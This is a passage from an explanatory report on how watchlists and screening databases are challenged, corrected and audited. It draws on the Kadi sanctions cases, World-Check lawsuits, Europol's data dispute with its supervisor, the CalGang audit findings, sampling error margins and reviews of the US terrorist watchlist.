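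*Fikre* matters to other listed people because suing can itself lead to removal. When someone who has complained to DHS TRIP also goes to court, the Threat Screening Center gives the agencies ten days to report anything that might affect the listing, according to GAO. This sensible check may get an innocent person off the list quickly. But if every removal ended the case, the government could avoid any ruling on the practice by removing people who sue. Just Security warns that officials could later relist someone they had removed, on much the same grounds.

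### Sanctions: Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

European judges have demanded more when a listing freezes someone's money. In October 2001 the UN Security Council's committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaida, and the European Union froze his assets. No criminal court convicted him. In its defence, the EU argued that it had to carry out the Security Council's decision.

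In its first *Kadi* judgment, in 2008, the EU's highest court annulled the freeze on Kadi's assets. It held that the EU had to respect his right to know the case against him and to have a court review it, even when acting on the UN's authority. The EU then sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and listed him again. In 2013 the court ruled for him again, holding that at least one of the stated reasons needed a solid factual basis and finding that none had one. Judges may examine a government's secret evidence themselves, but if the government won't show it to them, they have to decide without it.

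By then the UN had removed Kadi from its list after a review by the Ombudsperson, a post the Security Council created in December 2009 partly because of cases like his. The Ombudsperson reviews requests to come off the list of people associated with al-Qaida and, now, Islamic State. He or she spends four to six months collecting information from governments, then two to four months questioning the petitioner and putting the allegations to them as far as the governments permit. The Ombudsperson assesses whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing.

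If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off the list after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. Before 2011, a single member could block a removal.

By the early 2020s about a hundred people and organisations had petitioned the Ombudsperson, and roughly two thirds of the completed cases had ended in removal. That is about twice the rate for listed Americans who complained to DHS TRIP. The difference may be due partly to independent review and partly to the cases themselves, since many petitioners had been listed soon after the attacks of 2001 and had never had a proper review. The Ombudsperson still depends on governments, which can refuse to share their intelligence. People under most other UN sanctions can use only a contact office, which mainly passes their requests to governments.

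### Asking a company for its record

Osei can at least see what a data company holds about him. LSEG lets people ask whether they are in World-Check. Its subsidiary Refinitiv is a British company, so Osei can use the UK GDPR even though he lives in the United States. The company normally has a month to give him a copy of his data, and can take two more months if the request is complicated. He can also ask it to correct or erase the entry, and if it refuses, he can complain to the regulator or sue.

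Some databases are harder to challenge because their owners are abroad. Under the GDPR, a foreign company without a local branch may have to appoint a representative. One claimant sued the representative of World Compliance, a screening database with an American owner. Bindmans, a London law firm, reports that the court rejected the claim because a representative isn't liable for what the foreign owner did. The claimant would have to pursue the owner.

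Correction may be a more realistic aim for Osei than erasure. He could ask the company to add that he was never charged. In April 2026, an English judge gave a preliminary libel ruling on the meaning of three statements Essex Police had issued about its investigation of a journalist. According to Inforrm (2026), the judge found that the first two meant there were grounds to investigate her, but that the third did not damage her reputation because it added that the police would take no further action. Although preliminary, the ruling gives a screening company a reason to add "no charge" to Osei's entry, since doing so could protect it against a libel claim.

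### Suing World-Check

A person whose request the company refuses may need a lot of money to take the challenge further. Baltaci, a Turkish businessman, first appeared in World-Check in 2014 as a politically exposed person because he was Malawi's honorary consul in Istanbul. The database later wrongly flagged him as a terrorism risk. He sued in December 2020 and settled in April 2023, according to The Baron's *Database giant used by banks wrongly flagged up businessman*. Refinitiv removed the profile, withdrew the claims and paid £10,000 in damages and £180,000 towards his legal costs. In England the loser usually pays most of the other side's costs, so suing would be a serious risk for someone with an ordinary income and a doubtful case.

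*Refinitiv Settles Children's World-Check Privacy Claim* (Beaver, 2026) reports that a claim by grandchildren of Serbian politicians could have produced the first judgment on how data protection law applies to this kind of database. The claimants, aged eight and 17, argued, among other things, that Refinitiv had failed to inform them of the listing and had breached the rules on automated decisions. A judge approved a settlement on 20 April 2026, the first day of a planned five-day trial.

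*Refinitiv to delete politicians’ grandchildren from its World-Check database* (O'Donoghue, 2026) reported that the company would remove the profiles of four children. Comsure's *Refinitiv to delete politicians’ [PEP] grandchildren from its World-Check database* (2026) adds that the settlement terms were confidential and that accounts differed on whether the names had been removed. They probably had, since O'Donoghue and Inforrm both report an agreement to remove them. The settlement helped the children, but because of it no court tested LSEG's reason for not notifying the people it lists.

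Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Refinitiv could argue that its researchers write the records and the banks make the decisions, so it has automated nothing important. A claimant could answer that bank staff often just follow the alert. In 2023 the EU's highest court accepted a similar argument about a German credit agency, ruling that an automated score counts as a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. British judges may take that ruling into account but need not follow it. Comsure reported that a separate case against Refinitiv on Article 22 would go to trial in June 2026. No judgment appears to have been published.

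Wenjun Tian sought a Norwich Pharmacal order to make Refinitiv reveal who had created and updated his World-Check entry, as 5RB's *Judgment in Tian v Refinitiv Ltd* (2026) explains. Such an order requires someone caught up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, to help identify the wrongdoer. The High Court dismissed his claim on 11 June 2026 without deciding whether he was entitled to the names. Tian had issued the claim on 30 May 2025 and had four months to formally deliver it to Refinitiv, but took no steps to do so, according to Solicitors Journal's *Tian v Refinitiv Limited* (2026). Another claimant who met the deadline could still ask for the same order.

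The judge also refused to let Tian sue anonymously. Tian's name and the fraud allegations were already in a public judgment and in press reports about two London properties he had forfeited in a settlement with the National Crime Agency. The judge saw "a strong public interest" in identifying him, as quoted in *Take 10* (2026) by RPC, a law firm that acted for Refinitiv. The court agreed only to keep his home address out of documents it released.

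Having to sue under their own names is a deterrent for people who were never convicted. Osei's arrest may have appeared once in a local paper, and a lawsuit could bring it to far more readers than World-Check has. He would have a better argument for anonymity than Tian did, because so little about him is public. But the judge thought that reputation alone seldom outweighs open justice, since most lawsuits could embarrass somebody.

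### Answering reasons that nobody will give

People who challenge a government listing usually don't know what they have to disprove, and an innocent person can answer a specific allegation more easily than a vague one. If officials tell Osei only that he is "associated with a suspected terrorist", he can do little except deny it. But if they tell him that an informant saw him in the driver's car outside a warehouse on 14 March, he can produce the work order for the job he was doing across town.

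Disclosing a specific allegation can also expose a source. If only three people knew about the warehouse, the driver could work out who talked, and that person might be in danger. An intelligence agency may have learned of the meeting by tapping a phone the driver still uses. A foreign government may have shared the information on condition that nobody discloses it. Judges usually give these reasons for secrecy a lot of weight. The reasons are strongest while an investigation is running and much weaker for a ten-year-old tip about an associate whom nobody has investigated since.

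The Oversight Board suggested that the government consider letting lawyers with security clearance see the secret file. Cleared lawyers already represent detainees at Guantánamo Bay, so the American government has experience with this arrangement. Just Security welcomes the idea but notes that it would help only people who can afford such a lawyer.

Britain has used security-cleared lawyers called special advocates in deportation and other national security cases since the late 1990s. Once special advocates have read the secret evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with the person without permission. They can point out that an informant contradicted himself, but they can't ask the person where he was on a particular day. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on this in the case of foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial. It held that a suspect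 must get enough detail about the allegations to give the special advocate useful instructions, even if the evidence itself stays secret.

That rule concerned people in prison, and a government could fairly argue that it owes less detail to someone who only faces longer searches. It could still tell the person the kind of allegation and the rough period it covers. If Osei were told of "a link to a person arrested with you in March", he could explain the lift home, and the driver would learn nothing new.

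## Safeguards: separate categories, expiry dates and outside audits

Most people on a watchlist will never challenge their entry, because they don't know it exists. Mistakes in these entries will remain unless the organisation that runs the list, or someone outside it, looks for them.

### Separate categories

A list can record whether each person was arrested, charged, released without charge, acquitted or convicted. It can also record how reliable the evidence is, so that an officer can tell an anonymous tip from a bank statement. EU law already requires police to separate suspects, convicts and associates as far as possible. A useful list would also have an "outcome unknown" status. California's repository has no outcome for 37% of its arrests, so a clerk limited to "convicted" and "not convicted" would often have to guess.

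The labels change little unless the software uses them. In the formula that spreads scores through a network, every listed person starts with a value of 1. If the designers gave a convicted person 1 and someone awaiting trial 0.25, the driver's charge would give Martin Osei a score of 1/12 instead of 1/3, and the score would rise to 1/3 only if the driver were convicted.

The 0.25 is a guess. To choose it properly, a police force would have to compare how often the contacts of charged people and the contacts of convicts went on to offend, and its figures would depend partly on where officers were looking. Leaving every value at 1 is a worse guess, because it treats every charge as proven.

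Sorting people takes staff time, especially when the data arrive in bulk. Europol, the EU's police agency, fell behind with this work and ended up in a long dispute with its regulator.

### Europol's unsorted data

Europol analyses data that national police forces send it. The law allowed it to process data only on people in certain categories, such as suspects, victims, witnesses and informants, according to JURIST's *EU data supervisor orders Europol to erase data on individuals* (2022). Europol therefore had to sort people into these categories, but some datasets were so large that it did not do so, as Riehle (2022) explains in *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol*. If French police had seized the driver's phone and sent Europol a copy, the copy might have held the numbers of Osei, a dentist and a pizza shop, with nothing to show who was a suspect.

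The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, opened an inquiry in April 2019 and reprimanded Europol in September 2020. Europol responded by moving the unsorted data to a separate, secure store. EDPS (2022) accepted that this reduced the risk of analysts using the data or passing them on, but not that it made the storage lawful.

On 3 January 2022 the supervisor ordered Europol to erase any dataset that it had not sorted within six months of receiving it. Europol had twelve months to sort or delete its existing backlog, and had to report its progress every three months for a year.

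Europol said the order would impair its ability to analyse large and complex datasets for national forces. Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, said the potential risk "is huge", according to IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022). An investigator may learn only in the second year of a case that a number on a seized phone belongs to a supplier, and by then Europol would have deleted the number. The supervisor replied that six months was long enough to extract the critical data, and that otherwise people with no link to crime risked being wrongly associated with it across the EU.

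Lawmakers sided mostly with Europol. An amending regulation, in force since 28 June 2022, gives Europol 18 months to sort new data, which it can extend to three years. Europol may also keep unsorted data while it supports a specific criminal investigation that needs them. Transitional rules let it apply the new terms to data it already held, so most of the supervisor's order stopped applying about six months before the deadline for the old data. The supervisor challenged those transitional rules in September 2022. The EU's General Court dismissed the case a year later, ruling that the supervisor was not entitled to bring it. The court did not decide whether the rules were lawful, and the supervisor appealed.

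In 2025 the European Commission said it would propose a stronger mandate for Europol in 2026. Until a new law takes effect, Europol works under the 2022 limits.

The outside check worked in one respect, since the supervisor identified a problem that Europol had not fixed even after a reprimand. Elected lawmakers were entitled to decide that six months was too short. Changing the rules for data that Europol already held unlawfully is harder to defend, because an agency that expects such a change has less reason to obey the next order. Under the new limits, Osei's number could stay in a police system for three years before anyone decided whether he was a suspect, a witness or neither.

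### Expiry dates

An expiry date removes entries based on suspicions that everyone has forgotten. A watchlist still needs expiry dates even if its managers review entries when cases end, because they often never hear the outcome.

CalGang, a database that California police forces share to record suspected gang members and their associates, shows how a sensible expiry rule can fail. The software deletes a record after five years unless an officer adds new evidence of gang involvement, which restarts the five years. The California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) found 628 people whose deletion dates were beyond the limit, including 257 whose records were due to stay for more than a century. One record was due for deletion in 9997 because someone had dated an entry 9992.

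Software faults also kept three people in the database between seven and 13 years too long, and a server error at one regional centre stopped deletions for about two months. The auditors found 42 people who, according to their recorded birth dates, were less than a year old when police entered them. The database listed 28 of them as having admitted to being gang members.

These are mostly typing errors and are easy to find. The auditors searched the whole database electronically, which a police force could do every night. The rule for restarting the clock is harder to fix, because officers can restart it by noting that they saw the person with a documented gang member. If Osei kept working with the driver, he might never reach the end of his five years, even if he did nothing new. A stricter rule would restart the clock only for fresh evidence of the person's own conduct. It would drop from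 the database some real gang members who are careful never to carry or say anything incriminating, and whose company is the only clue.

### What the CalGang auditors found

In 2016 the database held more than 150,000 people. An officer generally needed two reasons from a list of ten to add somebody, including gang tattoos, gang clothing and time spent with known members. An admission during a jail interview was enough by itself.

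The auditors chose four police agencies and examined 25 people from each. They compared 563 recorded reasons with the files behind them, such as arrest reports and officers' notes.

| Agency | People without adequate support, out of 25 | Reasons without adequate support |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Police Department | 2 | 48 of 213 (23%) |
| Santa Ana Police Department | 3 | 15 of 104 (14%) |
| Santa Clara County Sheriff's Office | 1 | 20 of 127 (16%) |
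| Sonoma County Sheriff's Office | 7 | 48 of 119 (40%) |

In total, 13 of the 100 people and 131 of the 563 reasons (23%) lacked support. Neighbouring forces had added many of the faulty reasons, so the table doesn't rank the four agencies fairly.

The reasons based on arrests were among the worst. Officers had recorded 70 arrests "for offenses consistent with usual gang activity", and 29 of them failed the test. In nine cases the auditors could find no arrest at all. The other 20 were for common offences such as drug possession or breaking probation, which may have nothing to do with a gang. By this standard, Osei's arrest for possessing cocaine in someone else's car should not have counted. Sonoma's administrator disagreed and told the auditors that "possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime". That assumes the person belongs to a gang, which the arrest was supposed to help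 establish.

Evidence of association was little better. In 28 of 98 cases the files did not show that the companions were gang members, and some mentioned no companion. Sonoma had listed one man partly for admitting membership in a jail interview, but in that interview he said he was not currently a member and asked not to be housed with the gang. The only reason with any support was that an officer had seen him in the garage of a house that a known member had left.

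The auditors examined nine gangs, and the agencies could show that one had met the official definition when officers created its entry. They could not show this for the other eight, although several plainly met it later.

### After the audit

The auditors were lenient in accepting any tattoo or street that an officer's notes described as gang-related. "Adequate support" therefore meant that the database matched the paperwork, not that the person belonged to a gang.

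In January 2020 it emerged that Los Angeles officers had been falsely identifying people as gang members. By July prosecutors had charged three officers with falsifying records, and more than 20 others were under investigation, LAist (2020) reported. That month the department permanently left the CalGang database "given the extent of the inaccurate information found" (quoted in California Department of Justice, *System Integrity of the CalGang Database*, 2020). The state then barred every police force from using the department's entries, which made up nearly a quarter of the database's almost 80,000 names.

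In 2016 this same department had produced adequate support for 23 of the 25 people in its sample, and it was the only one of the four agencies where supervisors checked entries first. Such checks catch careless officers but not an officer who writes false notes, because the notes and the entry will agree. To find false notes, an auditor needs evidence that the officer didn't write, such as body camera footage or an interview with the person listed. California Department of Justice (2020) says that the police department's own internal audit uncovered significant misuse.

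The 2016 audit did change who controlled CalGang. Police had run it through committees of their own officers, with no basis in state law. Eleven regional administrators were each supposed to check 30 records a year, a total of 330 out of more than 150,000. In Sonoma, the sergeant who made about 95% of the agency's entries was also responsible for auditing the region. A law passed in 2017 put the state's Department of Justice in control, and *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 775* requires yearly audits to check that each newer record meets the standard of reasonable suspicion and has a lawful deletion date. The state publishes every agency's results and lists the agencies that failed to submit a form about misuse, according to the *Attorney General's Annual Report on CalGang for 2025*.

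This improves openness, but the agencies that use the database still do much of the checking. The State Auditor had also wanted a complete review of everyone in it, which a later follow-up, California State Auditor's *Report 2015-130 Recommendation 12 Responses*, rated only partially implemented. By September 2020 CalGang was down to 45,336 records, but this was mainly because Los Angeles had left, so the fall doesn't show that the remaining entries are more reliable.

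### How much a sample can show

Suppose an auditor draws 300 records at random from a database and finds that 30 lack support. The estimated error rate is 30 ÷ 300, or 10%. Another random sample would probably give a slightly different answer, so the auditor adds a margin:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *p* is the error rate in the sample and *n* is the number of records sampled. Using 1.96 gives a range that would contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such samples. With *p* = 0.10 and *n* = 300, the margin is about 3.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 6.6% and 13.4%. In a database the size of CalGang in 2020, that range would mean roughly 3,000 to 6,100 unsupported records.

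A smaller sample gives a much less precise estimate. If a regional administrator checked 30 records and found three errors, the estimated error rate would again be 10%, but the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. Halving the larger audit's margin would require checking 1,200 records instead of 300, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

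The formula applies only to a random sample. The State Auditor took 25 people from each of four agencies, regardless of the agency's size, and did not describe the choice as random. Its 13% figure is good evidence that unsupported entries were common, but not an estimate for all of California.

A single rate can also hide which people are most at risk of a mistake. Suppose the 300 records cover 60 people without a conviction and 240 convicts, and that 12 records in the first group and 18 in the second lack support. The overall rate is still 10%, but it is 20% for the unconvicted people and 7.5% for the convicts. With only 60 records, the 20% figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. An auditor who cares about unconvicted suspects should therefore draw a separate, larger sample of them.

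Even a perfect random sample of records can't show whether the list is useful, because accurate records may never help solve a case. To measure usefulness, auditors would have to follow a sample of searches and see what officers did next. The FBI had a unit that examined what police forces reported about people on the terrorist watchlist and why some reports were missing. The bureau closed the unit about five years before The Washington Times reported on it in January 2026, and could not say exactly why.

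An audit that samples only listed people cannot find dangerous people who were left off the list. The State Auditor did not test whether CalGang was complete, because the data were already too unreliable. A police force could cut its error rate to almost nothing by listing only convicted gang members, and a conventional audit would not count the other gang members it missed. Auditors can check for such omissions by taking people convicted of gang shootings in the past year and counting how many were on the list before the shootings.

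People whom police record only because of a link to someone else are the easiest for an audit to overlook. An entry stating that Osei was arrested with the driver is true, and the paperwork supports it, so an auditor would pass it even if he had lost a bank account because of it. Some people in a network have no entry of their own for the auditor to select. An audit could instead take 300 people who appear only as contacts and count how often officers searched for them, stopped them or sent their names to another agency.

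### Reviews of the terrorist watchlist

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, has concentrated on procedures in its work on the American terrorist watchlist. In March 2025 it made 24 recommendations to seven agencies, which agreed with all of them. It has published only 20 because two agencies considered the other four too sensitive.

Of those 20, 14 concern complaints and appeals, mostly by setting deadlines and monitoring whether agencies meet them. Two concern surveys of travellers who complained. The remaining four would help people who never complain. They call for the National Counterterrorism Center to review its nominations of Americans every year, to set time limits for correcting or removing Americans' records, and to monitor whether it meets them. They also call for the FBI's screening centre to track whether it completes its regular review of listed Americans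 on time.

These four recommendations are sensible, and dropping an investigation does little for the suspect if the list isn't corrected for a year. But they rely on the agencies to check themselves. None of the published recommendations calls for an outsider to compare a random sample of entries with the evidence, as the State Auditor did in California. The only one that the agencies had completed by August 2025 required an office in the Department of Homeland Security to monitor how quickly it answers complaints.

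A second GAO review, published in January 2026, covered state and local police. Half of the 26 officials interviewed said their officers were not adequately prepared for encounters with people on the list, and 16 knew of no training. GAO recommended that the FBI find out how consistently police report these encounters, plan better communication with police, and check what states teach officers about the list, and the FBI agreed.

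The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was better able to judge the entries themselves because its members can see classified files. It advised testing the 2023 identifying-data requirement. Officials could do this by comparing the share of potential matches that turned out to be the wrong person before and after the change.

The board could do little to press the point. The White House had told three of its members to resign by 23 January 2025 or be dismissed, The Record reported, and the board's watchlist report came out on the day of the deadline. The dismissals left the board with one member, and it needs three to finalise policy recommendations or open an inquiry. Its staff can still publish reports under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024, Nextgov reported. Critics dismissed the first major staff report, on foreign surveillance, as the work of a single member.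 Readers can no longer see whether members appointed by different presidents agreed with a report, though it may still be accurate.

The bill H.R. 4971, as published by Bill Sponsor, would require the Department of Homeland Security to check each of its new watchlist nominations for errors before sending it on, and to audit its nominations of Americans every year. The department would carry out the audits itself, so the bill would not provide for outside review.

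The outside body's powers also matter. The European supervisor could order Europol to delete data, and lawmakers had to change the law to get round the order. The American and Californian auditors could only make recommendations. California's legislature acted on its auditor's report within about a year, but there is much less public pressure to act when a watchlist's records are secret.

### Lost leads, cost and secrecy

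Californian auditors found that three agencies had used the CalGang database to screen job applicants or military recruits. They also found at least four appeal cases that referred to it in support of an expert's opinion, and one in which the jury apparently saw a printout. Police often argue that a wrong entry does little harm because the database only points officers to other files, and the auditors heard this throughout their work. That might be true of a database used only for that purpose.

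Delay is a more serious objection. Sonoma's administrator said that a supervisor's review would hold up entries, and that information is not usable intelligence until someone enters it. Courthouse News reported that Sonoma was the only agency to reject the audit's findings, and that its sheriff criticised the auditors for never having examined a criminal intelligence database before. Detectives looking for a gunman need the previous night's information, but an agency could enter a record at once, mark it "unreviewed" and have the software delete it after two weeks unless a supervisor approves it.

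At 15 minutes a record, reviewing all 45,336 people in CalGang once a year would take about 11,300 hours, or roughly seven full-time staff for the whole state. The agencies could afford that, and a smaller list would cost less to review. The burden on World-Check would be far greater, since it has millions of records and would have to follow criminal cases through the courts of nearly every country.

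Instead of deleting an entry, a compliance company could keep it and show the bank what it knows, such as "arrested March 2019, no charge found, last checked June 2026". The bank would keep its warning, and a clerk would see how old the warning was and how little it was based on. This would also meet a fair objection that companies could raise about large frauds still under investigation, that deleting an entry too soon exposes their customers to fines if the suspect is later convicted.

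Agencies also resist publishing results. The FBI had GAO leave out the total number of police encounters with listed people and the ten places that reported the most. A terrorist group might learn from a map of encounters where police are watching. An error rate for the whole list would reveal much less, and auditors could also publish separate rates for convicted people, unconvicted suspects and people recorded only as somebody's associate.
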